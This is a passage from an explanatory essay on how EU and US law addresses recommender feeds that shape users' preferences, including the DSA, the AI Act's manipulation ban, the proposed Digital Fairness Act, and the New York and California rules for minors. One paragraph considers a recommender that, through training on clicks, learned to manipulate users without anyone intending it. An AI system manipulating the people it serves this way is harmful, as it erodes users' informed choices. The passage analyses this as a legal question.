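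Article 38 requires more of very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Our motorcycle viewer could therefore leave the loop, but would have to know about the option and choose it, because Article 38 does not require platforms to make it the default.

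Whether the exit works also depends on the app's design. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to preserve it when users closed the app or moved to another section. The order covered users in the Netherlands and carried a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

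Leaving a profiled feed also has limits that a court order about the switch cannot remove. A feed of followed accounts need not use profiling, but the user may have followed those accounts because of the old ranking. Gauthier and colleagues offered this explanation for why switching X's algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on. If our viewer followed 40 motorcycle channels, a chronological feed would still show mostly motorcycle videos.

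Articles 34 and 35 give the Commission more room to act. Very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include adapting the recommender. A taste for motorcycles is unlikely to count as a systemic risk by itself, but compulsive use might. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through a combination of infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender. It suggested that TikTok might need to introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender. The finding does not establish a breach, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides.

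### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to the first account of the wrong. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if further conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

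For the motorcycle viewer, almost every condition is doubtful. The site may have used no technique beyond ranking, the viewer made an informed choice of each clip, and the harm, if any, is slight. The condition about decisions the person "would not have otherwise taken" also depends, again, on what the uninfluenced self would have chosen. A court could apply this condition fairly easily to a single purchase, but would struggle with 36,500 picks, each of which affected the next.

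It is harder to say whether the ban covers a recommender that learned to manipulate users without anyone intending it. The ban applies to systems that distort behaviour, whether or not they were designed to, and the Act's recitals add that the provider need not have intended significant harm. But the system must also use techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative, and it is unclear what "purposefully" means for a policy that emerged from training on clicks. The ban seems better suited to an assistant that encourages a vulnerable person's harmful urges than to an entertainment feed that gradually shifts its users' preferences.

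### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the old framework predates the "data and attention economy". The new rules would cover social media, video platforms, streaming services, shops and games, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

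Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft would explicitly count continuing to use a service as one. A feed's practices could therefore be unfair because of how they keep someone watching, even if that person never buys anything. The draft also recognizes that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, not only their age or a disability.

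Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the existing ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

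Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would mostly just have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered disabling them by default for everyone but rejected this, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to resent.

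In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, if turning off autoplay lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier table, sessions would shrink from 14 items to 11 and the user's utility would rise from 1 to 4. The users who would benefit most are those whose impulsive side usually decides, but they may be the least likely to look for the setting. Turning off autoplay would also leave the ranking unchanged, so our viewer would still get motorcycle videos, with a pause between them.

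ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any engaging medium, including books and television. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but it is weaker against the policy itself, because people can watch more than they want to without being ill, and the case for giving them an off switch doesn't depend on a diagnosis.

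The proposal would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the cases it enforces itself. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions.

### New York and California

The two American laws address history-based ranking more directly, but only for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act dates from 2024, and the state published its final rules in July 2026. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that the rules restrict feeds that use a child's previous likes or engagement and ban notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Large platforms must also check users' ages, and parents can allow the restricted features. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026)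 reports that the industry group NetChoice asked a federal judge in November to block the rules before they take effect on 25 January 2027.

California's SB 976 has similar provisions. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a non-personalized default feed for minors and a limit of one hour a day. Platforms need verifiable parental consent to send minors a feed based on their past behaviour. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that the contested provisions violated their freedom of speech. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block them, ruling that the companies were unlikely to win. He accepted that moderating content can express a platform's values, but wrote that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

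The models of preference change support only half of that description. A feed that follows past picks reflects them, but earlier menus helped produce those picks. The judge may still be right about the law, since his point was that the platform expresses no message through the ranking. But the models suggest that a feed can influence its audience without expressing anything, which is an argument for regulating it that the mirror comparison leaves out.

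The law also affects the audience's rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that it stops teenagers from receiving recommended content from other users (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). Without a parent's consent, a 16-year-old could no longer discover an unusual interest through a personalized feed. California has nevertheless gone further since the ruling. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law barring social media companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features (Law360, *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

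Both state laws make a non-personalized feed the default for minors, which Article 38 does not require. They don't protect adults, so a minor loses this protection at 18. Both laws restrict how a platform uses a minor's history but don't require the platform to delete it.

### Clearing the record

In the EU, a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right to have a record deleted. Article 17 lets them demand the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on and there is no other legal ground for it. Some platforms also let users clear or pause their viewing history.

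Deleting the record can matter a great deal if the record sustains the pattern. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, changing YouTube's record of what people had watched was enough to change its recommendations. But in the menu-and-memory model, the site's record is only a copy of the user's memory. If our viewer clears the record and the site goes back to showing motorcycles alongside one other subject, the viewer will still pick motorcycles about 94% of the time under the squared rule. After a hundred picks, the new record will look much like the old one.

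A viewer who wants their former tastes back would therefore have to rebuild them one pick at a time, and might reasonably want the site's help. These laws don't prevent a platform from offering a setting that gradually brings back cooking and news at the viewer's request. This would still steer the viewer, but towards a target they had chosen. If a regulator required it for everyone, the regulator would have to choose the target.
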